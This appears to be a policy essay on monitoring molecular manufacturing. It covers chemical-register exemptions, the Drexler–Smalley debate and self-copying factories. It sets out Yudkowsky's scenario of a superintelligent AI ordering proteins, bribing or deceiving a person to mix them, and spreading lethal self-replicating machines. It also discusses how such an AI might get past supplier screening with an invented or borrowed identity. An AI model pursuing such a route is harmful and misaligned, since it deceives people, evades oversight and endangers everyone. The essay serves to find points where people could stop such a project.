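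None of these registers would reveal much about AI, because a company reports the same facts whether an AI system or a chemist produced the design. The American rule also exempts small quantities made for research, companies with annual sales below $11 million, and films formed on a surface, which probably include much of what a chip factory makes at this scale. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still exempts DNA, proteins, viruses and microorganisms. The first working nanoscale machine would probably be a tiny amount of protein or DNA in a research laboratory, so both the research exemption and the one for DNA and proteins would cover it. These exemptions may still be sensible in a rule about chemical safety.

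Regulators can restrict the materials they know about. According to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the agency has reviewed more than 160 notices of new nanoscale chemicals since 2005, or about eight a year. It has limited some uses and required protective equipment or further tests. A government could add questions about AI to these notices, but it would also have to remove the exemptions, which would require thousands of biology laboratories to report routine work.

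### Drexler's factory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", devices that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. In his later work the assemblers became parts of a desktop factory, which would operate roughly as follows:

1. The smallest devices press molecules against a workpiece so that they bond at the right place. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.
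2. Conveyors carry the finished parts to larger devices.
3. Those devices join the parts into bigger ones, until the product is large enough to see.

In one proposed reaction, a device inserts a small carbon-bearing molecule into a strained bond on the workpiece. It then twists the molecule by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls it to break another, leaving carbon behind. Drexler calculated that such steps could happen millions of times a second with very few errors. He also argued that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so a factory made of them could produce a million times as much relative to its weight.

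### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article that the Foresight Institute quotes, he said that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, so fingers controlling each atom would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

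*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about whether molecular assemblers could work. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom, and Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. He argued that a machine only has to position a molecule, because the molecule's atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make a cell's proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

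Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented this as a concession. But Smalley then argued that enzymes need water, and that life has never used them to make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. By his argument, an assembler based on enzymes could make little beyond what biology makes, and one that worked without water would need a chemistry that nobody had discovered.

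Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. He said its machines would prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling which molecules met, and that if a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could choose a different reaction. Smalley expected that very few reactions would work reliably, leaving engineers with few alternatives.

Only experiments could show how long that list is. Smalley gave good reasons to expect that assemblers would be difficult to build, but he did not prove that they were impossible. Drexler had made detailed calculations but had not built an assembler.

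### The 2006 review and later laboratory work

Congress asked the US National Academies to assess part of this question. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) first considered self-assembly, in which molecules move about at random and settle into stable arrangements. Manufacturers already used it for materials and simple devices. It becomes unreliable for complicated products because nothing corrects the mistakes. If each of *n* parts has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that the whole product works is

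(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If one part in 10,000 goes wrong, a product with 1,000 parts works 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts works only about once in 22,000 attempts. Manufacturers can improve these odds by removing defective parts between stages, though that requires more than self-assembly.

The committee found Drexler's factory hard to evaluate because researchers had not demonstrated many of the key steps. His arguments used accepted science, but the factory's speed, error rate and efficiency could not be "reliably predicted". The committee compared such work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket travel and with studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space half a century after Tsiolkovsky wrote, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison gives little idea of what to expect. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

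Its review also complicates Smalley's argument about water. Some enzymes work at temperatures and pressures far outside the normal range for life, and the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis works in a region quite unlike ordinary water. But these examples are still far from a dry factory that makes diamond.

By 2004 researchers in Australia had used a scanning probe, an extremely sharp needle, to help place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. They have since used the technique to build small experimental quantum processors. Protein design has advanced much faster, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Scanning probes are precise but slow. Living cells can make designed proteins in huge numbers, but only from biological building blocks. As of late 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a machine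 that combined the precision of a scanning probe with the high output of cells, and Drexler's factory remained a proposal.

### Yudkowsky's protein order

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes how an AI far more capable than people might obtain such a factory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has told versions of this story for many years. In the 2022 version:

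1. The AI gets access to the internet and designs a set of proteins.
2. It emails DNA sequences to companies that send back the corresponding proteins.
3. It bribes or persuades someone, who doesn't know that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple factory, which builds more advanced machines.
5. Those machines make "diamondoid bacteria", tiny devices that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.
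6. The devices spread around the world, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

Yudkowsky notes that since AlphaFold 2, he less often hears the objection that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape, which is much easier than designing many new proteins that work together as a factory. In the laboratory study mentioned earlier, even redesigned versions of existing harmless proteins did not reliably keep their function. Far better AI might overcome this problem, but AlphaFold 2 doesn't show that it would.

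The move from protein to diamond in steps 4 and 5 is even more doubtful. It requires a machine that probably works in water to start making materials that biology has never made. Smalley and Drexler disagreed about whether this is possible. An older version of the story, quoted in a comment on the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, includes second and third stages of nanotechnology before the diamond machines. The extra stages make each step smaller but add more steps that all have to work.

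Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He claims more broadly that such a system could find some way to gain overwhelming power from almost any useful connection to the world, so showing that protein factories can't work would not refute him. But a government can't tell from the broader claim which products to watch, while the protein story at least includes an order that someone could refuse to fill.

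### Who could refuse?

| Step | Who could refuse | What they might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Design the proteins | The company running the AI | What the AI was asked to do, and its answers |
| Order the DNA or proteins | The supplier | The sequences and the customer |
| Mix the proteins | The person or laboratory hired | Unfamiliar materials and instructions |
| Build better machines | Perhaps a chemical supplier | Orders for ordinary chemicals |
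| Make copies from air and sunlight | Nobody | Nothing |

The supplier has the best chance of stopping the project, but today's screening software looks for known threats and would probably miss an entirely new protein. A supplier could hold every order for a protein with no known relatives until the customer explained the order, though this would delay many honest protein designers.

A supplier can check the customer without understanding the sequence. An AI with no legal identity would have to invent one or recruit someone who already had one. An invented scientist with no employer or publications might fail the check, but a real scientist deceived into thinking the project was ordinary research would probably pass, and could also do the mixing.

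The supplier would have more chances to notice something wrong if the AI needed to experiment. Yudkowsky himself says, in an argument about training AI safely, that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. If the AI could get everything right on paper, one order might be enough. If it needed 20 rounds of orders, and each had a 10 per cent chance of leading someone to stop the project, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of completing them all (0.9²⁰). These numbers are invented and assume that the rounds are independent, but they illustrate how needing more rounds would make the AI more likely to be stopped. Better simulations would reduce the need for trial and error, and with it the value of monitoring orders.

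### Factories that build factories

Chip monitoring works partly because a chip factory cannot build another chip factory. Anyone building one has to buy machines from companies such as ASML, and those companies or their governments can refuse the sale. Molecular manufacturing could differ. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a factory proposed by Drexler in which no single device could copy itself, but the devices together could make every part of another factory.

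The owner would need an outside supplier only for the first factory. If each factory took *d* days to build another, one factory would become

*N* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

factories after *t* days, provided that all of them kept building and had enough energy and raw materials. With one day per copy, an inspector who found a single factory on one visit could in theory find about a billion on the next, 30 days later. If copying took a month instead, there would be about 4,000 after a year.

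A billion one-kilogram factories would weigh a million tonnes, too much to hide, but a single factory could be kept in a cupboard and would be enough to start again. A government that wanted to eliminate the technology would therefore have to find every one. Biological weapons inspectors already face this problem with microbes, which can grow back from one vial. The government would also have no list of buyers, and if the factories ran on common chemicals, their owners' purchases would reveal little. A factory that could also make computers would undermine chip monitoring, because its owner would no longer need TSMC.

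Drexler has argued that some fears about self-copying machines are misplaced. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, partly in response to fears of "grey goo", runaway machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises the paper as arguing that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. In his exchange with Smalley, he also described a factory whose devices stay in place and work under computer control.

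This is a good reply to the fear of an accident, because a desktop factory is no more likely to escape and multiply than a printer is. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse. A useful factory doesn't need to copy itself but might still be able to, and Drexler told Smalley that the products of his factories would include more factories. He complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from competition between states, where a government might have a strong reason to use factories to build more factories.

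Phoenix and Drexler's approach could still help inspectors if the first manufacturers chose designs that limited what each factory could do. A factory might need a special chemical that only its maker sold, or run only jobs that have a digital certificate, as some proposals for DNA synthesizers would require. The maker would then see the owner's orders and could turn them down. But these limits would fail once any owner built a factory without them, so the maker would have to add them before selling the first one.
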